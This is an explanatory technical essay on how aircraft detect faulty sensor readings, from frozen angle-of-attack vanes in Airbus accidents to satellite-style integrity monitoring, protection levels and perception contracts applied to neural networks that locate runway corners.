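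Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off the affected air data unit if certain warnings appeared. The permanent fix, described in ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, removed the 1.2-second memory. The new software still averages vanes 1 and 2, but it adds checks that all three vanes agree. It also monitors each vane for oscillation and inconsistency over time, and rejects the air data unit for the rest of the flight if it finds either. Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009.

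### Two frozen vanes outvote a good one

Flight 72 involved one bad unit. Seven weeks later, two of the three vanes froze on XL Airways Germany Flight 888T, an A320 on a check flight before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without protecting the vanes properly, and water got inside. The aircraft crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board.

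Two of the three vanes froze at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, according to a Flight Safety Foundation article based on the French investigators' final report, BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010). Both are ordinary angles for cruise, so a range check would have accepted them. They differ by only half a degree, so a comparison of the three vanes would have supported them too.

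The crew later decided to test the aircraft's protection against stalling. They slowed at about 4,000 feet, although the Airbus manual for such checks set a minimum of about 10,000 feet, and waited for the protection to activate. It did not, because the frozen vanes still indicated a safe angle. The third vane was working and triggered the stall warning at 99 knots. The captain applied full thrust, but the automatic trim had moved the tailplane fully nose-up, and he did not correct it in time.

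*Hands across the sea*, by David and Sartorius (2011) of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, attributes the loss of protection to the two vanes having stopped at matching values. It also lists organisational causes, including the lack of training for such flights. It is less clear whether the computers formally rejected the third vane. On the closely related A321, the computers calculate with only vanes 1 and 2 for as long as they accept both. If the A320 did the same, the working third vane had no influence on the protection even before any rejection.

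In 2014, two frozen vanes had the opposite effect on a Lufthansa A321. Flight 1829 was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board when vanes 1 and 2 stopped at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. This had no effect at first, but the angle at which the protection acts falls as the aircraft flies faster, and it eventually fell to 4.2 degrees while the computers were working with about 4.5. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute after the descent began, the computers rejected the air data unit connected to the only working vane, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau.

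The captain levelled off at 27,000 feet, but had to keep pulling on his sidestick. A fault message pointed to vane 3, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off its unit, but doing so made no difference. The technicians then looked at the readings themselves and realised that the other two vanes might have frozen. The crew switched off unit 2, which disabled the protection, and the aircraft handled normally again.

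| | XL Airways 888T | Lufthansa 1829 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen readings | 4.2° and 3.7° | 4.2° and 4.6° |
| Error when it mattered | Too low, in slow flight | Too high, in fast flight |
| Stall protection | Did not act when needed | Acted when not needed |
| Working vane | Gave the stall warning | Rejected by the computers |

The Lufthansa readings stayed constant for about an hour and a half, through the sudden descent and the recovery. Each reading looked plausible on its own, but a frozen-value check could have used the implausible lack of change over time.

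EASA (2012), a directive from the European aviation regulator, describes an A330 on which all three vanes became blocked during a climb. The regulator suspected the conic plates fitted to the vanes, so the three sensors may have shared a design weakness. The US regulator, the FAA, first ordered airlines to replace conic plates with flat ones on the A320 family. After two vanes became blocked on an A321, apparently the Lufthansa aircraft, the FAA also required airlines to replace certain vanes and test their heating.

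### Other causes that several sensors share

Causes other than ice can also make several air data sensors fail together. Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2024), researchers at Airbus and the French laboratory LAAS, describe some of them in *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors*, which surveys more than 40 papers. Lightning can damage or even melt several probes. Damage to the radome, the nose cone that covers the radar, disturbs the air reaching the sensors behind it in ways that are hard to predict. Maintenance staff can also forget to remove the covers from the pitot tubes, which measure the pressure of the oncoming air.

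A pitot cover shows how a stuck pressure can become an error that changes with altitude. Aircraft computers find the Mach number M, the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound, from the total pressure P_t in the pitot tube and the static pressure P_s of the surrounding air. Below the speed of sound,

M = √(5[(P_t/P_s)^(2/7) − 1]).

Suppose the covers on all three tubes seal in air at normal sea-level pressure, 1,013 hectopascals. On the ground, P_t equals P_s and the computed speed is zero. As the aircraft climbs, P_s falls but P_t does not, so the computed speed rises whatever the real speed is. At 3,000 feet it is Mach 0.40, which happens to be correct for an airliner climbing at an indicated 250 knots. At 10,000 feet it is Mach 0.75, but the same airliner is flying at about Mach 0.45. All three tubes give the same smoothly rising reading, so it would pass a vote and a rate-of-change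 check.

A crew should notice the missing airspeed reading before take-off, but they get no such warning if ice seals the tube in flight. Lopes and colleagues also caution that the same cause does not always produce the same pattern of readings, and that simultaneous, matching faults may have other causes that are still unknown. A detector tuned to past accidents could therefore miss faults with a new cause or a different pattern of readings.

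### Was the classical model always incomplete?

These cases support the argument that the classical model of sensor faults, in which causes are known and units fail independently, was never complete. A sideslip can make two healthy vanes wrong at the same time, and careless rinsing of the fuselage can leave two vanes frozen at a believable angle. The A330's software flaw was in every copy for years but did no known harm until a particular pattern of inputs occurred. On this view, neural networks have made an old problem more visible, and engineers were wrong to think they understood conventional sensors well.

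The wider history of aviation software gives this view some independent support. The ATSB notes widespread agreement that when software contributes to accidents, it has usually worked as designed and the design was at fault. Airbus told the investigators that nobody could test every combination of inputs to a system as complex as its flight controls. Engineers who work on learned perception say much the same about testing a system on every possible image.

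But the classical model can be incomplete and still be good enough to build on. The same investigation found no clear evidence that flight control systems had generally fallen short of appropriate safety levels, despite earlier accidents involving their software. Exceptions to the model were rare enough that redundancy, pilots and later redesigns could cope with most of them. With learned perception, exceptions can be common. Zimmermann and colleagues' detector missed more than a third of the people in ordinary test photographs. Missing a person in a photograph is very different from an aircraft pitching down in flight, and current detectors may do much better, but a miss rate that high can't be treated as a rare exception.

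### What still differs

Engineers can list the physical causes of a fault and try to reproduce them. After the Perpignan accident, investigators sprayed a vane with water and showed that a small amount could get into the housing and, once frozen, block the vane. That result explained the accident and suggested that keeping water out could prevent another.

The list is less dependable than this example suggests. Investigators never found what triggered the spikes on Flight 72. They shook the faulty unit while rapidly changing its temperature, and exposed another of the same model to radio interference at about 2.5 times the level in its specification. They also flew the same aircraft for nearly 11 hours, partly near a naval radio station they suspected. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2009), none of these tests revealed a relevant fault. The manufacturer found nothing wrong with the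 Lufthansa vanes either. Even a test for a known cause can mislead. David and Sartorius found that manufacturers' waterproofing tests for qualifying vanes could mount them differently from how they sit on an aircraft.

A network's errors are easier to reproduce than a physical fault, provided that the aircraft recorded the picture, but a physical cause is easier to remove without side effects. Sealing a vane against water should not create new errors, whereas extra training on the runway crossing lowered TaxiNet's overall pass rate. Fixes to the hand-written software around a sensor can also have side effects, as when Airbus's remedy for the 1991 test flight allowed a new kind of error.

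Sensors also have the advantage of long service records. The model of air data unit on Flight 72 produced the data spikes on three known occasions in more than 128 million hours of operation. No learned perception component for airliners has a comparably long record. Those hours also cover many airlines, climates and routes, so the failure rate is more informative than one measured on a set of test pictures.

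However, an average can hide large differences between units, just as a network's average error rate can hide poor performance at dusk. Two of the three events involved the same unit, built in 2002. Even if it had never been switched off, it would have run for only about 54,000 hours by October 2008. That is at least one event per 27,000 hours, compared with an average of one per 43 million for the model. The ATSB thinks this unit's hardware was probably slightly more vulnerable than most to some rare trigger.

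Records are also too short to confirm the smallest probabilities. At the average pace of 1992 to 2009, the A330 and A340 fleet would need about 600 years to fly a billion hours. Airbus had to calculate its figure for two air data units being wrong together, and such a calculation can include only the causes somebody has listed. A network's developer, by contrast, can run millions of recorded pictures through it in a few days, but the resulting error rate holds only for the mix of conditions in those pictures.

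The third difference is that physics often provides a way to correct the error, or at least an independent check. A wing's lift equals ½ρV²SC_L, where ρ is air density, V is airspeed, S is wing area and C_L is the lift coefficient, which rises with the angle of attack until the wing stalls. As XL Airways 888T slowed from 167 to 99 knots, V² fell by a factor of about 2.8. To keep supporting the aircraft's weight, the wing needed about 2.8 times the lift coefficient, which at the same flap setting required a much larger angle of attack. The two vanes that stayed near 4 degrees therefore had to be wrong, even though they agreed with each other.

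No equation of this kind gives a network's error in haze or over repainted markings. An engineer can use geometry to calculate where a runway's corners should appear from a given position, but not to predict which pixels the network will mistake for a corner. Airflow also tends to vary gradually in normal flight, so engineers can reasonably estimate a correction between two speeds at which they have measured it, but a runway network's error can jump between two similar pictures.

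Checking a sensor with the lift equation requires the aircraft's weight and an accurate lift coefficient, which varies with the flaps and the speed. Lopes and colleagues report that models of such coefficients are not always reliable, and that errors in aircraft models often do not average out to zero and tend to vary during a flight. Wind and turbulence add to the difficulty, and a false alarm can distract pilots or trigger an unnecessary correction. Still, most of the methods they survey calculate what a sensor should read from other measurements. Such a calculation can show that two frozen vanes have outvoted a good one, as long as the calculation's errors are smaller than those of the frozen vanes.

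## Can the integrity test used for satellite navigation be applied to a network?

A lift calculation can show that two frozen vanes are wrong because it uses more measurements than it needs. Satellite receivers use the same kind of surplus. A receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and usually picks up more, so it can check whether all the signals fit one position. This check is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. In navigation, integrity means how far a pilot can trust a position, and it includes a timely warning when the position is unsafe to use. *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2012) reports that aircraft have used GPS with RAIM since the mid-1990s. *Advanced RAIM* (Berz, 2026) calls RAIM an essential component of most air transport operations today.

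A picture of a runway also provides more measurements than unknowns. The runway's four corners give eight pixel coordinates, while the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) is only six numbers. Researchers at Stanford and at A³, an Airbus subsidiary, have therefore tried RAIM on corners found by a neural network. The check uses only the network's outputs, so it works the same way regardless of the network's internal structure.

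### Three readings of one number

RAIM starts from the equation

z = Hx + v + f

where z is the list of measurements and x is the list of unknowns. The matrix H converts the unknowns into the measurements they would produce. Ordinary noise is v, scaled so that each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, and f is the fault, which is zero if nothing is wrong. For a satellite receiver, z contains the measured distances to the satellites, and x contains three coordinates and the error of the receiver's own clock.

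The best-fit estimate, x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz, minimizes the sum of the squared disagreements. The remaining disagreement is the residual, r = z − Hx̂. With n measurements, m unknowns and no fault, the squared length of r follows a chi-squared distribution with n − m degrees of freedom, a standard curve for sums of squared noise. The test rejects the measurements if this squared length exceeds a threshold. *Solution separation versus residual-based RAIM* (Joerger, Chan and Pervan, 2014) gives the derivation that the runway researchers use.

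Suppose three instruments, each with a noise standard deviation of 1, measure a quantity whose true value is 10. H is then a column of three ones, the best fit is the mean, and there are two degrees of freedom. With a threshold of 23, noise alone causes a false alarm about once in 100,000 tests.

| Readings | Best fit | Squared residual | Result | Error of the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8, 9.1, 10.4 | 10.1 | 1.6 | Accepted | 0.1 |
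| 10, 10, 15 | 11.7 | 16.7 | Accepted | 1.7 |
| 10, 10, 19 | 13 | 54 | Rejected | 3 |
| 19, 19, 19 | 19 | 0 | Accepted | 9 |

The last row has the largest error and the smallest residual because of how the fit divides a fault into two parts. One part lies in the column space of H, which means that some change in x could have produced it. The fit absorbs this part into the estimate, and only the other part reaches the residual. In the third row, the fault is (0, 0, 9). The fit absorbs (3, 3, 3), which is the error of 3, and leaves (−3, −3, 6), whose squared entries add up to 54. In the last row, the fault is (9, 9, 9), and the fit absorbs all of it. The fault adds nothing to the residual, so no threshold would detect it.

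For satellites, the simplest error of this kind is harmless. If every measured distance is 20 metres too long, the fit absorbs the excess into the clock error and the position stays the same. With a runway image, all six unknowns describe the aircraft's position or orientation, so any error the fit absorbs makes those estimates wrong.

### A bound on the errors that pass

The test accepts the smaller error in the second row of the table, where one reading is 5 too high. A receiver therefore also computes a protection level, a bound on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if a fault has gone undetected. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the largest error that the operation can tolerate, the crew must navigate by other means. For approaches that allow a descent to 200 feet before the pilot sees the runway, Blanch and colleagues give a vertical alert limit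 of 35 metres. The probability of a larger error without a warning must be no more than 10⁻⁷.

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, adapt this calculation to runway corners. Their formula is

PL = g·λ + k·σ

The first term covers an undetected fault and the second covers ordinary noise. The slope g is the error that a fault causes in the estimate, divided by the size of the residual it leaves. The method uses the largest slope across a list of possible faults and all the directions each fault can take. λ is the largest residual that a fault can leave and still escape detection more often than allowed.

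For the three instruments, we can assume that each has a fault with probability 10⁻⁴, that only one is faulty at a time, and that the permitted risk is 10⁻⁵. We allot half of that risk, 5×10⁻⁶, to faults and half to noise. The three possible faults have a total probability of 3×10⁻⁴, so the test may miss one in 60 of them. The test misses a fault with a residual of 6.8 that often, because noise sometimes brings the total below the threshold, whose square root is 4.8. A fault in one reading moves the mean by 0.41 times its residual, so the first term of the protection level is 2.8. The mean of three readings has a standard deviation of 0.58, and the risk allotted to noise corresponds to 4.6 standard deviations, which adds 2.6 and brings the protection level to 5.4.

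The readings 19, 19, 19 pass the test with an error of 9, well outside that bound. The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only faults in a single reading, and here all three are wrong. Bruvik and colleagues point out that without a restriction on the possible faults, the protection level would be infinite. The protection level therefore depends on which faults are on the list and how probable each one is.

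### Where satellite fault rates come from

For satellites, the probabilities are based on a long record. The FAA's *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring Performance Analysis Report* (2025) draws on a worldwide network of receivers and lists the seven known GPS faults from January 2008 to June 2023, each on one satellite. In June 2012, for example, an update to one satellite's orbit data introduced a 1,700-metre error that lasted 26 minutes. In all seven cases the satellite's status was "healthy" while its signal was wrong, so status flags did not reveal these faults, just as they did not reveal a bent vane.

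GPS operators commit to at most one such fault per 100,000 satellite-hours. Thirty satellites over fifteen and a half years make about four million satellite-hours, so seven faults are roughly a sixth of the number permitted.

Engineers call a fault in one satellite narrow. A wide fault has a common cause and affects several satellites of one constellation, such as GPS or Europe's Galileo. Berz's examples include wrong data about the Earth's orientation and failures in the ground system. Wide faults are the satellite equivalent of the readings 19, 19, 19, and the original RAIM did not account for them. By 2012, Blanch and colleagues thought that simultaneous faults could no longer be ruled out. They describe a newer method, advanced RAIM, which assigns each constellation its own probability of a wide fault. The FAA currently uses 10⁻⁸ for GPS and 2×10⁻⁴ for Galileo.

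To guard against a fault that affects a whole constellation, the receiver calculates a second position without that constellation and compares it with the position from all the satellites. This method, called solution separation, works only if the receiver can use another constellation. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) proposes a different statistic, a type of residual, for most faults, but it uses solution separation when a whole constellation is suspect because the residual cannot be computed in that case.

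Advanced RAIM also keeps a chi-squared test as a sanity check. If the residual is too large even though every comparison of positions has passed, Blanch and colleagues take it as a sign of a fault that is not on the list, and the receiver is not allowed to use its protection level. This is a sensible precaution against unexpected faults, but it cannot detect a fault that leaves no residual.

Ground stations will monitor the satellites continuously and keep the fault probabilities used by aircraft receivers up to date. Berz describes monthly updates, with a first service for horizontal navigation around 2026 and one for vertical guidance around 2030.

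### Runway corners in place of satellites

A camera does not depend on the radio beams that instrument landing systems use to guide aircraft, and it also works when satellite signals are missing or jammed. Other aircraft and vehicles on the ground can disturb the beams, so controllers may have to keep areas of the airport clear to protect the signal, according to *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026).

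Before the runway work, *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) applied RAIM to drones that find their position from visual features. Classic RAIM assumes that at most one measurement is faulty, but each visual feature supplies two or three measurements, depending on the camera set-up, so one bad feature spoils several at once. Similarly, one misplaced runway corner spoils two of the eight numbers.

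In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues trained networks to find the runway's four corners. For each corner, the network produces a coarse map of likely positions and takes their weighted average, which can locate the corner to a fraction of a pixel. It also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate. RAIM needs these standard deviations to scale the noise, and the filter that combines the camera with other instruments needs them too. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* adds such uncertainties to another runway network so that the filter can use them.

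The team used 10,093 pictures for training and 1,261 for validation. The three networks of this design had average errors between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels and ran at 30 to 60 pictures a second on a laptop. The researchers then chose one network for the integrity test. They calculated the pose that best fitted the corners it predicted, projected the known runway back into the picture from that pose, and measured the mismatch. On the validation pictures, the squared residuals closely followed the chi-squared curve. This is a notable result because a neural network's errors need not have the distribution that the satellite test assumes.

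They tested a fault they describe as common, in which the network mistakes something nearer for the far end of the runway. They simulated it by moving the far end 184 metres closer in every validation case, and the residuals were clearly separate from the normal ones. The test works here because the runway's true dimensions are known. If only the far corners move, the runway in the image is 184 metres too short for its width, and no aircraft pose would produce that image.

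If all four corners moved together, as in the earlier example of the wrong marking, the runway would keep its length and a wrong pose would fit it perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test gets weaker as the corners' errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

The good result also calls for caution because the fault was artificial and the same every time. The team also cropped each picture around the runway before the network received it, so the experiment left out the step in which a system might choose the wrong runway. They call for further tests on real-world pictures. The last step of the printed algorithm also appears to be backwards. It rejects a picture when the chi-squared density is high, which happens when the corners fit well. The paper's text instead describes rejecting large residuals, which is what Bruvik and colleagues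 do.

### The network supplies its own noise figure

A satellite receiver gets its noise figures from elsewhere, whereas this network supplies both the measurement and the uncertainty the test uses to judge it. A wrong uncertainty changes the outcome. In the earlier example with readings of 10, 10 and 19, if the instruments overstate their noise as 2 instead of 1, the scaled squared residual falls from 54 to 13.5 and the test accepts the bad reading. If they understate it as 0.5, the false alarm rate rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 18.

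The test therefore needs good calibration, but the chosen network was slightly overconfident even on ordinary pictures. The researchers suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. They added RAIM because a network's stated uncertainty is unreliable on unfamiliar pictures.

Protection levels give some defence against overstated noise. Bruvik and colleagues show that the level is proportional to the standard deviation of the corners, so a network that doubles its stated uncertainty also doubles the level, and the system is more likely to declare itself unavailable. Understated noise is worse because it shrinks the level, and the extra alarms that should accompany it occur only if the corners disagree.

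### Protection levels for a runway picture

The 2025 work could reject a bad set of corners but could not bound the error of an accepted set. Bruvik and colleagues supply the bound. They list the possible faults as sets of misplaced corners, and a set belongs on the list only if the remaining corners are enough to determine the pose. With n corners, m unknowns and s misplaced corners, this requires

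s ≤ n − m/2.

With four corners and six unknowns, s can be at most 1. If one corner is wrong, the other three still provide six numbers for the six unknowns. If two are wrong, the other two provide only four numbers, so some errors in the wrong pair will leave no residual. The test detected the 184-metre error, which involved two corners, because that error gives the runway the wrong proportions, but it cannot bound every two-corner error.

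If inertial sensors supply the aircraft's orientation, only the three position coordinates are unknown. The limit then rises to 2.5, so the method can cover two bad corners. Adding points along the runway's edges also raises the limit. With five points, the method can cover two bad ones even if the orientation is unknown.

Bruvik and colleagues calculated protection levels for a simulated runway 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide. They assumed a noise of 1 pixel in each coordinate and set the permitted risk and the rate of false alarms at 10⁻⁵. The four corners give eight coordinates, and solving for six unknowns leaves two degrees of freedom, as with the three instruments, so the threshold is again 23. The table gives the levels along the direction of flight, which are the largest.

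| Points on the runway | Distance to the runway | Unknowns | Along-track protection level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 km | Position and orientation | Over 700 m |
| 4 | 2 km | Position only | Under 140 m |
| 4 | 1 km | Position and orientation | Over 400 m |
| 20 | 1 km | Position and orientation | About 32 m |
| 30 | 1 km | Position and orientation | Under 26 m |

The along-track level is large because the camera faces the runway almost head-on. A small move forward and a small change in pitch shift the corners in the image in nearly the same way, so the fit can barely separate the two. On a three-degree descent, 700 metres along the track corresponds to about 37 metres of height.

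The sideways and vertical levels are much smaller, between 24 and 52 metres for the full pose. When the orientation is known, they fall to about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres vertically at 2 kilometres. That vertical level is well inside the 35-metre limit for satellite approaches, although that limit applies at a permitted risk a hundred times smaller.

The results for 1 kilometre are probably a little better than a normal approach would give. The simulated camera was 150 metres up, more than twice as high as an aircraft on a normal three-degree approach would be at that distance, and a runway's length is easier to judge from higher up. All the levels also come from simulations without a neural network or real pictures, and the researchers leave tests with those for later work.

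Using more points averages out the noise, which reduces its share of the bound in proportion to 1/√n. It also makes a single bad point stand out, which reduces the fault's share even faster. Both effects assume that the points' errors are independent. Even without a common cause, if each of 30 points has a fault rate of 10⁻⁴, the probability that at least two are wrong is about 4×10⁻⁶, nearly half the permitted risk.

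### When all the corners move together

The fault rate of 10⁻⁴ per corner is an assumption. Bruvik and colleagues say that calibrated fault statistics exist for satellites but not for networks that predict such points. They also assume that the corners fail independently, and their argument depends more on this second assumption. If faults are independent, the probability that two or more of the four corners are wrong is about 6×10⁻⁸. That is less than one per cent of the permitted risk, so leaving such cases off the list hardly matters.

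But all four corners come from one network and one picture, so a common cause could affect them all. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much this could matter. If each corner has a fault probability of 10⁻⁴, the probability of a fault event is about 4×10⁻⁴. Suppose that one event in ten, an invented share, moves all the corners to where they would appear from some other pose, and far enough to be dangerous. The residual test would catch none of these errors, and their probability would be 4×10⁻⁵, four times the total permitted risk of 10⁻⁵. Even a share of one in 40 would account for all of the permitted risk.

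The test could miss an error caused by the parallel runways described earlier. If the network marks the wrong runway's corners perfectly, the residual is close to zero even though the position is 400 metres off. Using 30 points instead of four would only shrink the protection level around the wrong position.

Knowing the aircraft's orientation lets the test detect some errors it would otherwise miss. Suppose a knock turns the camera sideways by half a degree, which shifts the whole runway by about 64 pixels in the simulated camera. If the orientation is unknown, the shift can be fitted as a turn of the aircraft, with almost no residual. If the orientation is known, the shift has to be fitted as a sideways movement. A real sideways movement would shift the near corners further than the far ones, so the equal shift leaves a large residual. The test still misses the parallel-runway error, because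 an aircraft could be 400 metres to the side with the same orientation.

Milder correlation also causes trouble, even without a fault. If the correlation between the noise in the three instruments rises from 0 to 0.8, the standard deviation of their mean rises from 0.58 to 0.93. The average sum of squared residuals falls from 2 to 0.4, because readings that err together differ less from one another, so the fit looks better even though the estimate is worse. If engineers measured the correlation between corners, they could include it in the noise model, and the protection level would grow to reflect it. They would still need a separate probability for the gross coherent errors.

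There are too few validation pictures to establish that probability. The 1,261 pictures contain 5,044 corners, so a fault rate of 10⁻⁴ would produce about 0.5 faulty corners on average. A developer would need about 300,000 independent pictures with no coherent errors to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that such errors affect fewer than one picture in 100,000. Successive frames from one approach would not count as independent.

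The assumed rates also don't specify a time period, which makes a large difference for a camera. Blanch and colleagues give the permitted probability of losing satellite guidance as 8×10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds. A camera taking 30 pictures a second takes 450 in that time. If each has an independent 10⁻⁵ chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 15 seconds is about 0.0045, more than 500 times the satellite allowance. The errors are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but estimating how much lower requires recordings of enough whole approaches.

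A designer can still apply the satellite engineers' method for constellation-wide faults to the whole camera system. The designer assigns a probability to the fault "all corners wrong" and checks for it by comparing the position from the camera with one calculated without it. In the calculation above, coherent errors had a probability of 4×10⁻⁵. If the designer reserves half the permitted risk for them, the comparison may miss up to one in eight, which is a modest requirement as long as the invented share of one in ten is not far too low.

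Finding the second position is the harder part. Bruvik and colleagues want the camera particularly for places where satellite signals are missing or degraded, so a satellite receiver, the natural source, may be unavailable or unreliable there. Inertial sensors can carry the last good position forward for a while, with a growing error. Even a rough position would expose a 400-metre error caused by confusing two parallel runways. It might well miss a coherent error of 20 metres, which on a runway 50 metres wide would put the aircraft 5 metres from the edge.

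## What should take the place of a list of fault types?

Protection levels still depend on a list of faults, and no engineer can list every scene in which a network might be wrong. Researchers have proposed three replacements for such a list. An error model gives the probability of each error in each kind of scene. A perception contract limits the error to what the controller can tolerate. The third method puts a table of the network's measured mistakes into a probabilistic model of the whole control loop.

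### Error models for each kind of scene

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted an error model that replaces both the sensors and the neural networks of a self-driving car in simulation. The model takes the true list of objects around the car, W, and returns the list the car would perceive, W + E, where E is the error. The simulator therefore does not have to draw realistic camera images.

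To fit the model, they replayed nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 recorded drives of 20 seconds each, through Apollo's perception software. The true objects in the recordings are marked twice a second. The team matched these with Apollo's detections that were at most 10 metres away, and counted unmatched objects as missed. They then sorted the results by the object's place in a grid of 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, and by how much of the object was visible, in four levels. This gives 480 cells out to 100 metres.

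Each cell has seven parameters. Five describe a bell curve for the errors in distance and bearing. The other two give the probability that the car will detect an object at the next step, one for when it has just detected the object and one for when it has just missed it. Estimates for cells with few examples also draw on neighbouring cells.

The last two parameters determine how long misses last, so they can show a difference in safety between cells with the same detection rate. Suppose the car detects 80 per cent of objects in each of two cells. In the first cell, a detected object has a 95 per cent chance of being detected half a second later, and a missed object has a 20 per cent chance. A miss then lasts 2.5 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 35 metres. In the second cell, both chances are 80 per cent, and a miss lasts 0.6 seconds on average, or 9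 metres of travel.

Piazzoni and colleagues then ran Apollo's driving software 500 times in each of several scenes. When a pedestrian walked into the road, the car with only a camera came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2 per cent of runs. Cars with lidar, alone or combined with camera and radar, never came that close. The camera-only car detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position errors were so large that the software did not predict the collision. A slower vehicle ahead made the camera-only car drive more slowly, which reduced its figure to 59.0 per cent.

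The software is old, so these percentages are weak evidence about today's cameras. The model also leaves out phantom objects, wrong labels, wrong sizes and the weather. Without label changes, it could not reproduce the Tempe crash. Its bell curve makes gross errors extremely rare, even if real ones are not. The average position error in each cell is fixed, but the model draws the rest of the error anew at every step, so it does not represent an offset that lasts for one whole encounter. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that properly validating a model fitted to real recordings would take physical tests.

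### Perception contracts

A controller can often cope with a wrong position if the error is small enough. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, use this to write a specification for a network. For each true state x of the aircraft, such as its position and heading, the contract M(x) is a set of acceptable estimates. It must meet two conditions within a stated range of states and surroundings:

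- conformance: the network's estimate always lies in M(x);
- correctness: if every estimate lies in M(x), the aircraft stays in the safe region.

Suppose an aircraft must stay within 5 metres of a centreline, and each second the controller removes half the offset that the network reports. If the network's error never exceeds 2 metres, an aircraft 5 metres off the line gets an estimate between 3 and 7 metres, and moves between 1.5 and 3.5 metres back towards it. A constant error of 2 metres would leave the aircraft 2 metres off the line, which is still safe. A bound of 6 metres would be too loose, because a constant error of that size would take the aircraft outside the limit.

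The proof holds for any sequence of errors within the bound, including repeated errors, which defeat voting and averaging.

Li and colleagues applied the method to a simulated landing from 2.3 kilometres out. A network found points on the runway, and a geometric solver calculated the aircraft's position from them. The researchers varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun. For each aircraft state, they fitted a centre, which allows for systematic bias, and a radius, which allows for scatter. A program then calculated all the paths the aircraft could take with estimates inside that radius. Whenever some paths left the safe region, the procedure divided the starting positions, dropped the lighting conditions with the worst errors and fitted a new contract.

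After 12 rounds, the procedure found a contract for which the calculated paths were safe. The aircraft stayed in the safe region in all 30 random landings under the remaining lighting conditions. Under the conditions that the procedure had dropped, 8 of 10 landings were unsafe. Dim and very bright light caused trouble, as one would expect. But the network also failed in nearly normal light when glare from the sun washed out the runway, though sun at the same angle helped in dimmer light. A permitted range of brightness would not have accounted for this effect of the sun's angle.

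The weak point is that the proof requires every estimate to lie inside the contract, but only 92.4 per cent of the roughly 40,000 samples did. In the 30 test landings, 98.6 per cent of 30,000 estimates did. If the misses were independent, a landing with 1,000 estimates would have about one chance in a million of keeping them all inside the contract. Misses probably cluster, so more landings than that would meet the contract, but the proof does not cover the rest. The safe landings are encouraging test results, and they suggest that the controller can also tolerate some errors larger than the contract allows.

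A formal bound on the conformance rate is available, but it is expensive. If a share p̂ of n independent samples conforms, then with probability 1 − δ the true share is at least

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Li and colleagues wanted a margin of one percentage point and 99.9 per cent confidence, which takes about 34,500 samples. A margin a tenth as large would take a hundred times as many. The bound holds only for the mix of conditions that produced the samples.

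*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises related work by Hsieh and colleagues for relying on measured agreement without a formal bound of this kind. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts during operation. The system works out which true states could have produced the current estimate and acts on the riskiest. In the centreline example, an estimate of 4 metres means a true offset between 2 and 6 metres, so the controller would act as if the aircraft were 6 metres off. This makes the system more cautious, but it still fails if the network's error exceeds the contract's bound.

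### Confusion matrices in the control loop

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) points out that a contract cannot quantify safety if the network does not meet that contract. The paper extends a method that does give a probability of failure. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) had applied that method to TaxiNet.

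That method starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each answer for each true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the aircraft's heading into three classes and its offset from the centreline into five. They used 11,108 pictures supplied by their industry partner. The matrix for the heading was:

| True heading | Network reports straight | Network reports left | Network reports right |
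|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

These percentages replace the camera and the network in a model of the aircraft. At each step, the model draws an estimate from the row for the true state, the controller chooses a turn, and the aircraft moves to a new state. A standard program, PRISM, adds up the probabilities of all sequences that end in an error, such as leaving the taxiway or turning more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction.

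The published model is small enough to follow two steps by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. The matrices for heading and offset together give a probability of 0.61 that the controller keeps straight, 0.27 that it turns right and 0.12 that it turns left. After a right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and heading right. The controller then turns right again with probability 0.037, which in the model means exceeding 35 degrees. The probability of this error within two steps is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 per cent. A real aircraft doesn't turn in such large jumps, so the figure mainly illustrates the method.

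The model draws each estimate independently, but a real network's errors tend to persist from one picture to the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test pictures are independent samples from a fixed mix of conditions.

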